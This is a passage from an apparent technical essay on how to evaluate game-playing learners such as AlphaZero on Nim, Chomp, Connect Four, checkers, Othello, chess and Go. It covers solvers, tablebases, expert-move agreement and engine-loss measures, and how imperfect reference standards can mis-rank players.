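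The value network's scores are hard to interpret because most positions are won. An estimate counts as correct if it is positive in a won position and negative in a lost one. Only 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions are lost, so a network that predicted a win every time would score 90%. On seven heaps, 41,472 positions are lost, and the same constant guess would score 94%. Chance level is therefore 50% only if the test set had equal numbers of wins and losses, and Zhou and Riis describe theirs simply as 10,000 randomly sampled positions.

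The network may have done worse than a constant guess because self-play gave it a different mix of positions. The winner and loser take turns, so about half of its training positions were labeled "loss". The policy results are better evidence of failure, since Zhou and Riis compared them with a random policy.

### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the right result from the starting position against any opponent, and an expert if it finds a best move in every position that legal play can reach. These terms closely match Allis's weak and strong solutions, but they describe a player instead of a game.

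One example is a Nim board with one heap of two counters and many heaps of one, say 100. The first player wins by taking both counters from the heap of two. The players must then take the remaining counters one at a time, and the first player takes the last one. A learner who moves first can therefore win every game from this position by memorising one move.

An expert also has to handle positions where the heap of two remains but some of the single counters are gone. If the number of single counters left is even, it must take both counters from the heap of two, and if the number is odd, it must take one. Every other move loses. There are 2^100 such arrangements, and a champion's opening move prevents all of them.

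The five-heap agent shows a similar gap. In the opening position, its policy gave a probability of 97.9% to the only winning move, which takes the whole heap of nine. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the heap of nine, but the policy gave 97.4% to taking eight. The search tried the winning move once in 65,536 simulations and about nine times in 4 million. This position arises only if the first player opens by taking one or two counters from the heap of seven, so an agent that always opens correctly could face it only as second player.

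Zhou and Riis measure a champion by its Elo rating, but beating earlier versions of itself does not meet their own definition, which requires the right result against any opponent. Games against a player that uses the nim-sum would be a more direct test. The seven-heap agent would probably fail it when moving first, because it did not find a winning opening move even with 4 million simulations.

### Why parity is hard to learn

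Each binary digit of the nim-sum depends on the parity of a column, meaning whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. Changing any one digit in the column reverses its parity, so seeing most of the heaps may not help a player judge the position. Suppose a player can see heaps of 1, 3 and 5, while a fourth, hidden heap is equally likely to have any number of counters from 0 to 7. The position is lost only if the hidden heap has 7. If the visible heaps are 1, 3 and 4, it is lost only if the hidden heap has 6. The chance of a loss is one in eight in both cases, so seeing the three heaps doesn't help the player predict the result. In chess, by contrast, a player who can see only half the board and is a queen ahead there is probably winning.

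Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, each meant to improve their predictions slightly. With parity, a rule that uses all the digits but one can be as bad as guessing, so early in training there is little to show which adjustments would help. Zhou and Riis (2023), in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels*, recount a proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that, for random strings of digits, the information in the training signal shrinks exponentially with length. In experiments by Shalev-Shwartz's team, a standard network did no better than guessing once the strings had 30 digits.

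Self-play adds wrong labels. AlphaZero learns from final results, so in a game without draws, a position's label is wrong whenever the players make an odd number of mistakes from there on. Riis (2024), in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, estimates how quickly this weakens the signal. If each of the next L moves has an independent chance ε of reversing the result, the label is right with probability

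½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^L.

A random game on the seven-heap board lasts about 16 moves. With a 10% chance of a reversal on each move, the label for the opening position would be right only 51% of the time. With a 1% chance and 50 moves to go, it would be right 68% of the time. Riis describes the second case as close to a coin toss, but labels that are right 68% of the time are still useful if there are enough games. The formula also assumes that any move can be a mistake, whereas in Nim only a player with a winning move can make one.

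To find out how many wrong labels a network can tolerate, Zhou and Riis trained one to compute the parity of strings and falsified some of the labels. The network was recurrent, like the one in their Nim program, so it read the digits one at a time. On strings of 100 digits, it failed to learn parity when more than 5% of the labels were wrong. Short strings are much easier, and a small recurrent network learned parity perfectly on strings of 20. The seven-heap board has only 49 counters, so the 5% limit may be too strict for it, but choosing a winning move there requires four parities at once, one for each binary digit of the heap sizes.

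Parity can cause a network to make errors in chess too, but search often corrects them. Zhou and Riis tested Leela on a chess position built to imitate a small Nim game. The policy assigned a probability of 50.4% to a losing move and 20.7% to the winning one. But the value network evaluated both moves correctly, and the search switched to the winning move after a few simulations.

### Is the network to blame?

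In an earlier version of the Nim paper, Zhou and Riis emphasised the wrong labels and the mix of training positions. In the revised version, they attribute the failure mainly to "a deeper representational bottleneck" in the network and support this with two control experiments on five heaps.

Zhou and Riis replaced the network with tables that stored a separate policy and value for each position. The tables reached about 80% accuracy, and their policy was about twice as accurate as the network's. Self-play can therefore find most of the winning moves on this board, so the network must cause much of the shortfall. The value result is less informative, because guessing the same value for every position would score 90%. Tables can't apply what they learn in one position to another, so they would be much less useful on seven heaps, where many positions would rarely come up.

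The other experiment changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The network learned to play correctly within ten rounds, and Zhou and Riis conclude that parity was the obstacle in ordinary Nim. But the new game is also easier because taking a single counter is always a best move, so the network only has to learn to do that. A game without parity in which the best move varied between positions would be a better control.

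Riis also gives a mathematical argument about networks with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. As the Nim board grows, no such network of manageable size can find a winning move in every won position if it sees only the current position. This result concerns boards of unlimited size, so it does not rule out a network that plays seven heaps perfectly, which even a lookup table could do.

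### Showing the network an earlier position

Riis proposes giving the network the previous position as well as the current one. Suppose a player has just left heaps of 3, 5 and 6, which have a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent takes one counter from the heap of five. In binary, that heap goes from 101 to 100, so only its last digit changes. The player can restore the nim-sum to zero by changing the last digit of another heap, as long as this makes the heap smaller. Taking one counter from the heap of three does this and leaves 2, 4 and 6. The player only needs to work out how one heap changed, without calculating the nim-sum of the whole board.

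The first version of the paper showed that a network could learn this in theory but left open whether one could in practice. The revised version describes an experiment with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. Riis generated a million examples, each by making a random move from a position with a nim-sum of zero, then trained two networks on the winning replies. One received only the current position and chose a winning reply about 8% of the time, close to the rate for random play. The other also received the previous position and reached 54% after 23 passes through the data, 99% after 67 and 99.998% after 178.

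The first network's training answers were all correct, so wrong labels can't explain its failure. But it was a plain network with two hidden layers, and another type might succeed without seeing the previous position. With 20 heaps, each digit of the nim-sum is the parity of 20 digits, and a small recurrent network learned to compute parity at that length in experiments by Zhou and Riis.

The near-perfect score also covers only positions where the opponent had already been losing before moving, so the network only had to hold on to a win. The previous position gives no such shortcut to a player who has to find the first winning move, or whose opponent has just failed to exploit a mistake. The network also did not learn from self-play, and Riis leaves open whether it would learn the rule that way.

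The same paper explains why more search may fail to make up for a poor network. If both players always take a single counter, the first player wins exactly when the total number of counters is odd. The result gives the last binary digit of the nim-sum, but repeating the same playout gives only that digit again. Riis therefore trained a network to imitate four rules of play, which take 1, 2, 4 or 8 counters at a time where possible, and whose results together give all four digits. This method correctly classified all 2,000 test positions as won or lost, compared with 76.8% for the single-counter rule alone. But Riis designed the four rules using the known solution to Nim, and whether a program could find them for itself is another open question.

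### Chomp and Connect Four

Kong and colleagues tested whether earlier positions help in Chomp, this time with self-play. They also tried adding the solver's answers to the training. For each entry below, they graded 60 self-play games from three separate training runs. The table gives the share of moves that matched one of the solver's best and the number of error-free games.

| Game | Plain AlphaZero | With recent positions | With solver answers |
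|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 60.9%; 0 games | 48.3%; 0 games | 94.8%; 34 games |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 47.4%; 0 games | 46.3%; 0 games | 100%; 60 games |
| Connect Four | 78.5%; 0 games | Not tested | 84.9%; 0 games |

In Chomp, plain AlphaZero got the opening move wrong in all 60 games on each board, which alone explains why no game was error-free. Because the games come from only three training runs, they are better counted as three failures to learn the opening on each board than as 60 independent failures.

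Showing the network the three most recent positions did not help in Chomp, and on the smaller board the program did worse. Kong and colleagues point out that a move in Nim changes one heap, while a move in Chomp can remove a large block of squares. Comparing two Chomp boards therefore doesn't reveal a simple matching reply. Their program also had to learn from self-play, whereas Riis's network was given correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the game or the training method mattered more.

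Plain AlphaZero found every winning move in the two square-board games that Kong and colleagues print, one on a nine-by-nine board and one on a ten-by-ten. On a square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a single row and a single column of equal length. Whenever the opponent then moves in the row or the column, the player copies the move in the other. The ten-by-ten board has about 185,000 positions, but this strategy avoids nearly all of them. A program can therefore become a champion on a square board while knowing little about the rest of the game.

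The published ten-by-eleven game fits the explanation suggested for the Nim ratings. Plain AlphaZero got the first three moves wrong, but after that, with much of the board gone, it found a winning move every time there was one.

These self-play games also allow an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Kong and colleagues found that players went on to win from 3% of lost positions on the smaller board and 4% on the larger. The opposite error, a won position whose player went on to lose, is much more common. The loser of a Chomp game always makes the last move, so the winners must have faced slightly less than half of all positions. But 62% of the positions on the smaller board were won, and 68% on the larger. Counting both kinds of error, about 15% to 17% of the labels would be wrong on the smaller board and 21% to 23% on the larger.

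These games come from the finished programs, and the labels were probably worse early in training. The rates are well above the 5% that stopped a network from learning parity on long strings. The comparison is only suggestive, because Chomp has no known rule as simple as parity.

### Training and testing with the same solver

In the version trained on solver answers, Kong and colleagues left the search and self-play unchanged but added a term to the training loss that rewards the network for giving high probability to the solver's best moves in positions from its own games. On the ten-by-eleven Chomp board, the resulting program played like a champion from the starting position but was not an expert, since it made no mistakes in 60 full games but made six in 35 random positions.

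A sample of 35 is too small to measure how far it falls short. Two standard errors on either side of its score of 29 out of 35 give a range of 70% to 96%. The same calculation for plain AlphaZero's 33 out of 56 in Connect Four gives 46% to 72%.

The error-free games may also depend partly on memory, since the program had probably already received the solver's answers for many of the positions in them.

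In Connect Four, using the same solver for training and testing creates another problem, because its best moves are the fastest wins and slowest losses. A program trained on them learns this preference and then scores better on a test that rewards it, even if it throws away just as many wins. Kong and colleagues print one game by each version (plain AlphaZero's is the 39-move game described earlier):

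| Errors in the printed game | Plain AlphaZero | With solver answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gave away a win or draw | 5 | 3 |
| Changed only the speed of the result | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | **3** |

The total fell by five, but only two of those five were mistakes that changed the game value. One game by each version isn't enough to show how much of the overall rise from 78.5% to 84.9% comes from speed, but counting the outcome-preserving moves in all 60 games would be. Chomp doesn't have this problem because speed doesn't affect its scoring.

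### Would more training help?

The training runs were short. Kong and colleagues used 7,000 self-play games per run for Chomp and 14,000 for Connect Four, compared with 75,000 for the AlphaZero.jl agent. They tested only the final version from each run and did not vary the amount of search or the network design. Their results show that plain AlphaZero had not learned to play correctly by the end of these runs, but do not rule out that it would have with ten times as many games.

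In the Nim study, the limited search during training may have been a bigger handicap than the number of games. With 100 simulations and 49 opening moves on the seven-heap board, the search could try each move only about twice. If the value estimates are also close to zero, the search has almost no basis for preferring one move to another, and the policy learns from the search's choices. Zhou and Riis report that changing the settings made little difference, but they did not test every combination and do not claim to have proved that AlphaZero can't master Nim. They suggest trying networks that ignore the order of the heaps. Theirs had to learn from examples that heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 5, 3, 1 have the same value, although the rules of Nim guarantee it.

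## When the full game cannot be solved

An evaluator can grade a move exactly only if a solver or table can value the positions the move leads to. As games get larger, the number of positions grows so fast that these values soon become unavailable.

| Game | Positions | Solved by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 5,478 | Strongly: a draw |
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10^12 | Strongly: the first player wins |
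| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | Weakly (2007): a draw |
| Othello | about 10^28 | Weakly (2023): a draw |
| Chess | about 5 × 10^44 | No, only endings with up to seven pieces |
| Go (19 by 19) | about 2 × 10^170 | No, only much smaller boards |

John Tromp estimated the figure for chess and calculated the one for Go exactly. His counts for Connect Four confirmed Böck's. The Othello figure is a rough estimate.

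*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) estimates what it would take to solve checkers by storage alone or by search alone. A table of every position would need 5 × 10^20 entries, and even excellent compression might only reduce it to 10^18 bytes, or a million terabytes. For search, the paper makes assumptions that favour the solver: games last 70 moves, 23 of them are forced captures, the other moves offer eight choices each, and alpha-beta search always tries the best move first. The search would still have to examine 8^(47/2), or about 10^21, positions, which would take tens of thousands of years at a billion positions per second.

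Their proof combined the two methods. They built tables for all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces, which fit into 237 gigabytes. They then searched forwards from the starting position until each line reached the tables, which happens fairly quickly in checkers because captures are compulsory. The forward search examined about 10^14 positions, about one in every five million in the game.

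For *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) used a modified version of Edax, a strong Othello program, to solve 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. Edax examined about 1.5 × 10^18 positions to do this. At the speed Takizawa reports, a single 3-gigahertz processor core would have needed about 1,300 years.

In both games, the number of positions searched was roughly 10,000 times the square root of the total number of positions. If the same were true of chess, solving it would take around a hundred million times as much searching as Othello did. This is only a rough estimate because it extrapolates from two games. In Go, even the square root of the number of positions is about 10^85, far too many for any computer to search.

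### What a weak solution can grade

Weak solutions are feasible because they leave out most positions, so an evaluator can't use them to grade every move. In checkers, Black moves first and has seven opening moves. The 2007 proof gives an exact value for only one of them, the move from square 9 to square 13, which draws. It shows only that the other six do not win. That is enough to prove that checkers is a draw, but an evaluator relying on this proof can't tell whether a learner that opened with 9-14 kept the draw or made a losing move. Schaeffer and colleagues had solved some other openings separately. If one side makes a losing mistake later, the proof may not show how the other side can win.

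Once ten pieces are left, the tables give the value of every position, so the evaluator can grade every move. These positions make up less than a ten-millionth of the total, but many games reach them because captures are compulsory.

After ten moves of Othello, there are 2,958,551 different positions in which the next player can move, counting rotations and reflections as one. Takizawa's proof needed results for only 2,587 of them, fewer than one in a thousand. Later in the game, Edax can solve positions as needed, although the hardest ones with 36 empty squares take a lot of computation. Exact grading is therefore practical for most of an Othello game, but for roughly the first 24 moves it depends on whether the game is still in positions the proof covers.

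Takizawa's program never loses, but after its opponent blunders it may draw a game it could have won. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) addresses this by defining a level of solution between weak and strong. One player always chooses a best move, breaking ties by a fixed rule, and the other may play any legal move. A semi-strong solution gives the exact value of every position that can then arise, whichever of the two moves first.

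This lets the evaluator grade every move a learner makes against the perfect player, including moves that follow earlier mistakes. In a Connect Four experiment, such a solution needed 9,074 times fewer positions than a strong one. Takizawa also built one for Othello on a six-by-six board, storing about 97 million positions. An attempt to list every position on that board ran out of storage.

A semi-strong solution is less useful for grading self-play because once both sides have made mistakes, the game has probably left the positions the solution covers. The game can also leave them if the perfect player chooses a different but equally good move from the one in the solution.

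### Smaller boards and late positions

An evaluator who needs exact answers for every move can use a smaller version of the game or test only positions near its end. In Go, players place stones on the points of a grid to surround territory and capture enemy stones. The standard board has 361 points, and Kharma and Schintke (2026) solved boards with up to 30 in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*. Their program proved the result for the five-by-five board in 16 minutes on six processor threads, and they give the first values under the superko rule for 23 other boards.

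Superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Most earlier solutions used a simpler rule against repetition, with special conventions that made a position's value independent of how the players had reached it. On the four-by-seven board, Black wins by 28 points with best play under the older rules, but by only 12 under superko. If White received 20 points in compensation for moving second, Black would win under the older rules but lose under superko. The evaluator must therefore use a solution for exactly the rules that the learner plays by.

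Under superko, two games can reach the same arrangement of stones but allow different moves, because their earlier positions differ. A table with one value per arrangement can therefore be wrong. Storing the whole history with each position would avoid this error, but the solver could then almost never reuse a result. Kharma and Schintke found a way to reuse most proofs. The main condition for reusing a proven win in another game is that none of the winner's moves recreates a position that has already occurred in that game. If superko forbids one of the loser's moves instead, the loser has one fewer option and the proof still holds.

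The rule of thumb that players should not fill their own eyes also fails under superko. An eye is an empty point surrounded by a player's own stones, and filling it usually just makes those stones easier to capture. But on a board with one row of twelve points, a search that skipped eye-filling moves for the player trying to win could not prove Black's two-point win. In one winning line, Black fills an eye and loses three stones on the next move, but the sacrifice changes which positions can recur later. An evaluator who graded by the rule of thumb would mark Black's move as a mistake.

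Late positions have the advantage of coming from the real game, but each extra piece makes the tables much larger. In checkers, adding the eleven-piece positions would have meant storing another 260 trillion, more than six times the number with ten or fewer pieces. Chess starts with 32 pieces, and its complete tables stop at seven. A learner could play every seven-piece ending perfectly and still lose most of its games long before reaching one.

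### Do the results carry over?

When a game is small enough to solve, the learner's own search can also cover much of it. With six squares empty in noughts and crosses, there are at most 720 ways to finish the game, so a search with 800 simulations could in principle try them all. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so 800 simulations can't even cover every pair of a move and a reply. A good score in the small game may therefore reflect search that would help much less in the full game.

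Leela's results in chess endings fit this pattern. Search reduced mistakes by a much smaller factor with five pieces than with four, although the five-piece ending may simply have been harder.

Scoring the network without search removes this advantage, but learning may also become harder as the game grows. The Nim program's policy did much better than chance with five heaps but hardly better with seven. Testing only the smallest board would have been misleading. An evaluator should therefore test several sizes and look at the trend for some warning that the method is starting to fail.

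Small boards can also pose different problems from the full game. On a five-by-five Go board, Black can capture or surround everything and win by 25 points. On the full board, about seven points compensate White for moving second, and players have to balance fights in distant areas. A learner could master the small board without meeting most of the decisions that matter on the large one.

Failures don't necessarily carry over either. AlphaZero-style programs struggled with Nim but play chess and Go far better than any human. To predict what will happen in a larger game, the evaluator needs to know why the learner failed in the small one. If the cause was parity, the failure will matter mainly in games or positions where parity decides the result. A more general problem is value estimates that favour the wrong move and that only a deep search can correct. Leela made such mistakes in small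 chess endings, and KataGo's failures in solvable Go endgames look similar. Such mistakes probably occur in middle games too, where no table can reveal them, but we can't tell from the endings how common they are there.

### Agreement with expert moves

Without exact answers, an evaluator can compare the learner's moves with those of experts. Arthur Samuel did this in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), using about 250,000 positions from published master games. Most of the games were draws. In the others, he used only the winner's moves.

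Samuel compared two ways of evaluating a position. The older one was a weighted sum of features, such as which side controlled its back row. The newer one looked up combinations of features in "signature tables", so a feature could be good in one combination and bad in another. Griffith had refined Samuel's learning method in *A New Machine-Learning Technique Applied to the Game of Checkers* (1966), and Samuel credits Griffith with the first successful version of the tables. That version used eight groups of five features. Each feature could favour one side, favour the other or be even, which gave 3^5 = 243 combinations per group.

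To measure agreement, Samuel counted the other legal moves in each position. L is the total number that the program rated below the book move, and H is the number that it rated equal or higher. The score is

C = (L − H) / (L + H).

If a position has six legal moves and the program rates the book move above four of the others and below one, its score there is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. A program that always rated the book move highest would score 1, and one that never rated it above any other move would score −1. Random ratings would give about 0 if there were no ties.

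| Book moves analysed | Signature tables | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 336 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| 10,762 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 50,294 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 173,091 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

A score of 0.48 means the program rated the book move above 74% of the alternatives, compared with 63% for a score of 0.26. The program looked only one move ahead except when captures were pending, so these results depend almost entirely on how it evaluated positions.

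Samuel also tested the signature tables on 895 representative moves. The program rated the book move above all others in 38% of cases, and rated exactly one other move as high or higher in a further 26%. Because many positions have two equally good moves, Samuel added these figures and estimated that the program would make an acceptable move 64% of the time without looking ahead. His figures imply an average of about six legal moves per position, so random ratings would put the book move first about 17% of the time and in the top two about 33% of the time. The program clearly did better than chance, but the 33% baseline makes its 64% less impressive.

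The deeper problem is that agreement with a book does not measure correctness. Suppose X opens noughts and crosses in the centre and a book recommends the top left corner for O. All four corners draw, so a perfect player that chose among them at random would agree with the book only 25% of the time. Samuel's allowance for a second good move is sensible, but it gives credit even when the higher-rated move loses.

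The book can also be wrong, as Samuel recognised. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared the main lines of their 2007 proof with published human analysis of checkers, they found only unimportant errors in the analysis. Expert moves were therefore a fairly reliable standard in those lines, although the comparison provides little evidence about unusual positions.

Griffith returned to the subject in *A Comparison and Evaluation of Three Machine Learning Procedures* (1974). The paper compared two new evaluation methods with Samuel's weighted sum, using two measures of agreement with expert moves. Both new methods agreed with the experts noticeably more often than the weighted sum did. They did about equally well, although one was much simpler.

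Better agreement with experts did not guarantee better play. In an unpublished epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), Samuel admits that the signature tables never fulfilled their promise. Even players below master level found the tables' weaknesses and steered the program into positions it played very badly.

The 1967 paper suggests why the book test missed this. Some combinations of features were so rare in master games that their table entries were empty after 100,000 positions. Samuel hoped these combinations would also be rare in play, but the program met many more kinds of position when it looked ahead, and an opponent could lead it into others. A test on book positions rarely used those entries, whereas an exact solver could have graded the program's moves in any position its opponents led it into.

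### Test positions with agreed answers

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by choosing positions where experts agree on the best move. The best-known early example in chess is the Bratko–Kopec test, which Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko described in *The Bratko-Kopec Experiment* (1982). It allows two minutes for each of its 24 positions. Twelve are tactical, meaning that a concrete sequence of moves wins or gains something. In the other twelve, the answer is a lever, a pawn move that challenges an enemy pawn and changes the structure of the position.

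The player may name up to four moves in order of preference. The right move earns 1 point in first place, 1/2 in second, 1/3 in third and 1/4 in fourth. This gives credit for nearly finding the answer, but different abilities can produce the same total. A player who always puts the right move second scores 12, and so does a player who puts it first in half the positions and never lists it in the others.

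Some of the tactical answers are provably correct even though chess is unsolved. In the first position, Black is to move and the pieces stand as follows:

| Side | King | Queen | Rook | Bishops | Pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | c1 | e3 | f7 | c4, f2 | a2, b2, c2 |
| Black | b8 | d6 | d8 | d7 | a7, b7, e5, g6, h6 |

Black moves the queen to d1 with check, and the white king has to capture it. Black's bishop then moves to g4, opening the line for the rook behind it, so both pieces give check. The king can go only to c1 or e1, and the rook mates on d1 in either case. Anyone can verify this by hand, so the answer is as reliable as one from a tablebase.

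The lever positions have no such proof. In the second position of the test, the recommended move advances a white pawn from d4 to d5, where it challenges a black pawn on c6. Experts recommend it based on their judgement of the middle game that follows. If a program chooses another move, it may have evaluated the position badly, or the move may be just as good.

Kopec and Bratko gave the test to people with known ratings as well as to programs, and stronger players tended to score higher. An evaluator can therefore estimate a rating from a score, but only roughly. A player who has a 50% chance of solving each position, naming one move for each, would average 12 points with a standard deviation of about 2.4. That player's scores on two equally difficult sets could easily differ by several points with no change in ability.

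The link can also differ between people and programs. The programs of the time did relatively better on tactics than on levers, so a human and a program could have the same total but very different strengths. A rating scale based on human scores works only if the two kinds of skill improve together, which may not happen in a self-taught player. Reporting the two halves separately would at least show the difference. The positions have also been public for decades, so a developer can tune a program to solve them without making it much better at chess.

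### Strong engines as judges

A strong chess program, or engine, can judge any position, so the evaluator doesn't have to rely on published games or a small test set. Engines usually express their evaluations in pawns or hundredths of a pawn (centipawns), with +1.00 meaning an advantage worth about one pawn. The loss on a move is

loss = E(best move) − E(move played),

where E is the engine's evaluation after the move, from the side of the player who made it. The average over many moves gives a measure similar to average regret, but with the engine's estimates in place of true values. Here are four imaginary moves by one player:

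| Position | After the engine's best move | After the move played | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| 2 | +0.4 | +0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | +0.2 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| 4 | +9.0 | +7.0 | 2.0 |

The average loss is 0.85 pawns, or 85 centipawns. The last move contributes more than half of the total, although the player almost certainly still has a won game after it, so its true regret is probably zero. Without that move, the average falls to 0.47 pawns. The third move is much more likely than the last to have cost half a point or more.

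Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko dealt with this in *Computer Analysis of World Chess Champions* (2006) by leaving out positions in which one side was already far ahead. They also skipped the opening, where players often follow memorised moves. They judged the play using the engine Crafty, which searched twelve moves ahead, six by each side.

Searching deeper can reverse an engine's evaluation of a move. In the pawn ending described earlier, Leela preferred the drawing move at 1,600 simulations and the winning one at 2,700. If Leela were used to score other players at 1,600 simulations, it would count the winning move as an error and the drawing move as correct. Without the tablebase, an evaluator would see that the two searches disagreed but not which was right. The deeper search is usually more reliable, but Leela sometimes switched away from a winning move as it searched further.

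Evaluation errors also raise the average loss, even when the engine is equally likely to rate a move too high or too low. Suppose two moves are equally good and the engine misjudges each one by 0.1 pawns, independently and in a random direction. At least one of them will be rated too high three times out of four, so the higher of the two evaluations is on average 0.05 too high. A player who chooses between the moves at random therefore shows an average loss of 0.05 pawns without making any mistakes. With four equally good moves, the average loss is almost 0.09. A deeper search should reduce these errors, which would lower the measured loss even if the player made the same moves.

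Average losses are therefore comparable only if they come from the same engine at the same depth and from similar positions. The engine also has to search the best move and the move played equally far. If it searches twelve moves ahead from the position before the move and twelve from the position after it, the second search reaches one move further into the game, and part of the measured loss may come from that difference.

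Rankings can be more stable than the losses they are based on. In a 2008 follow-up, Guid and Bratko concluded that a deeper search was unlikely to reverse the order of champions whose scores clearly differed. The engine's own errors matter much more when players have similar scores or when a learner has become stronger than the engine.

Solved positions are a good way to measure those errors. Before relying on an engine, the evaluator can run it on tablebase endings at several depths and count how often it chooses a move that gives away a win or a draw. This count will probably understate the engine's errors in middle games, because search works so well in small endings, but it can show that a given depth is inadequate.

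The Othello proof offers a rarer check on positions from early in the game. Takizawa first had Edax evaluate the 2,587 positions after ten moves, for at least ten seconds each, and used the evaluations to predict the results that the proof would need. All the predictions were correct. This is strong evidence that a good engine can judge Othello openings well, although the positions were not a random sample and Edax spent longer on the close ones.

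Edax did less well deeper in the search, where a few positions that it rated as very one-sided took a great deal of computation to solve. Takizawa suspects that Edax's evaluation contains systematic errors, especially in positions that seldom occur in real games. A self-taught player with unusual habits may reach such positions.

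## When the player becomes better than the standard

A book of master games or a strong engine is an imperfect reference, one that is usually right but can be wrong. Its errors hardly matter while the learner is weak, because most disagreements are the learner's mistakes. As the learner improves, it makes fewer mistakes while the reference makes as many as before, so eventually most of the moves that the evaluator marks as wrong are right.

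### What agreement measures

Suppose that every position has exactly one correct move, which the reference chooses with probability q and the player with probability a. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that they never choose the same wrong move. They then agree only when both are right, which happens with probability aq.

A perfect player has a = 1 and scores q. If the reference is right 90% of the time, the perfect player scores 90%, while a copy of the reference, which repeats all its mistakes, scores 100%.

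The player and the reference disagree in a share 1 − aq of positions, and the player is right and the reference wrong in a share a(1 − q). So the player is right in the following share of the disagreements:

a(1 − q) / (1 − aq).

For 1,000 positions and q = 0.9, this gives:

| Player's accuracy (a) | Disagreements | Player right | Reference right | Both wrong | Share in which the player is right |
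|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 550 | 50 | 450 | 50 | 9% |
| 90% | 190 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 47% |
| 99% | 109 | 99 | 9 | 1 | 91% |

An evaluator who counted every disagreement as a mistake would charge the 99% player with 109 mistakes instead of 10.

The agreement rate doesn't show whether the player or the reference is better, because swapping their accuracies, a and q, leaves the product unchanged. An agreement of 85.5% could mean that the player is right 95% of the time and the reference 90%, or the other way round.

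### When the ranking survives and when it reverses

If the evaluator only wants to rank players, a poor reference may be good enough. Under the assumptions above, every player's accuracy is multiplied by the same q, so their order stays the same.

The order also survives if players sometimes hit on the reference's wrong move by chance. Guid and Bratko give a formula for positions with n wrong moves, all equally likely as mistakes:

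agreement = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)/n.

In their example, three players are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the reference is right 70% of the time, and n is 10. The measured scores are 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. All three are far too low, but the order is correct. The formula gives better players higher scores whenever q is greater than 1/(n + 1), which means whenever the reference does better than a random choice.

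A poor reference makes small differences harder to detect. An evaluator with exact answers needs about 1,200 positions to separate a player who is right 99% of the time from one who is right 98% of the time by two standard errors. With a reference that is right 90% of the time, the evaluator needs about 9,900 positions if each player gets a separate set, but only about 1,300 if both get the same positions, because both players then lose the same points to the reference's errors and the gap between them isn't affected.

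All this depends on the errors being independent. If a player shares the reference's errors, the ranking can reverse. Suppose the reference is right in 900 of 1,000 positions:

| Player | Correct moves | Reference's mistakes repeated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference | 900 | 100 | 100% |
| Copy that has corrected half the mistakes | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| Perfect player | 1,000 | 0 | 90% |

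A learner that started by imitating the reference and then improved through self-play could pass through all three rows. Each time it corrected a mistake it had copied from the reference, its agreement score would fall, so an evaluator who kept the version with the highest agreement would keep the worst one.

The table also suggests that a score above q is a warning sign, because a player can't get one by skill alone. If the reference is right 90% of the time and a player agrees with it 95% of the time, the player must be repeating the reference's mistakes in at least 5% of the positions.

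Where several moves are equally good, a copy also gains agreement by sharing the reference's habits as well as its mistakes.

### AlphaGo Zero and professional moves

Something like this happened in Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from self-play, with a network of the same design trained on human games. The human games came from KGS, an online Go server, and most of the players were amateurs. The researchers tested both kinds of network on professional games.

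| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network, after 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-taught player predicted professional moves less well but beat the human-trained player within the first 24 hours of training. After three days, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals. Judging the players by their agreement with professionals would have wrongly ranked the human-trained player above the self-taught one.

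Go often offers several moves of similar value, and a network trained on human games learns which of them people prefer. The gap of about five points therefore doesn't mean that the professionals were wrong in 5% of positions. Because full-sized Go is unsolved, nobody can say how much of the gap comes from human mistakes and how much from human taste. The two measurements also tested different abilities, because the networks predicted moves without search, while the players used search in their games and so relied on their value estimates too.

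The last column of the table measures how well each network predicted who won the game, a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a move. The figures are mean squared errors, and a network that rated every game as even would score 0.25. AlphaGo Zero did better than the human-trained network in the table, although the paper's text contradicts this. The comparison isn't fair, because the researchers gave the prediction of results only a hundredth of the usual weight when they trained on human games, to keep the network from memorising the games.

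The stronger of the two versions of AlphaGo Zero, which had a larger network and trained for longer, also agreed with professionals more often. This is what the derivation predicts, though two versions provide only weak evidence. Agreement can still rank players that learned the game independently of the reference, but it fails when one player learned from human play and the other did not.

AlphaGo Zero's choice of corner openings shows how a player can move past the human standard during training. After ten hours, it favoured a weak corner move. After 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which is common in professional games. Later it came to prefer a variation unknown to professionals. An evaluator using a dictionary of joseki, the standard corner sequences, would have recorded a steady improvement followed by a decline.

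### Endgame theory corrected by tablebases

In Go, the evidence that the experts were wrong is indirect. In chess endings, tablebases have settled the matter position by position.

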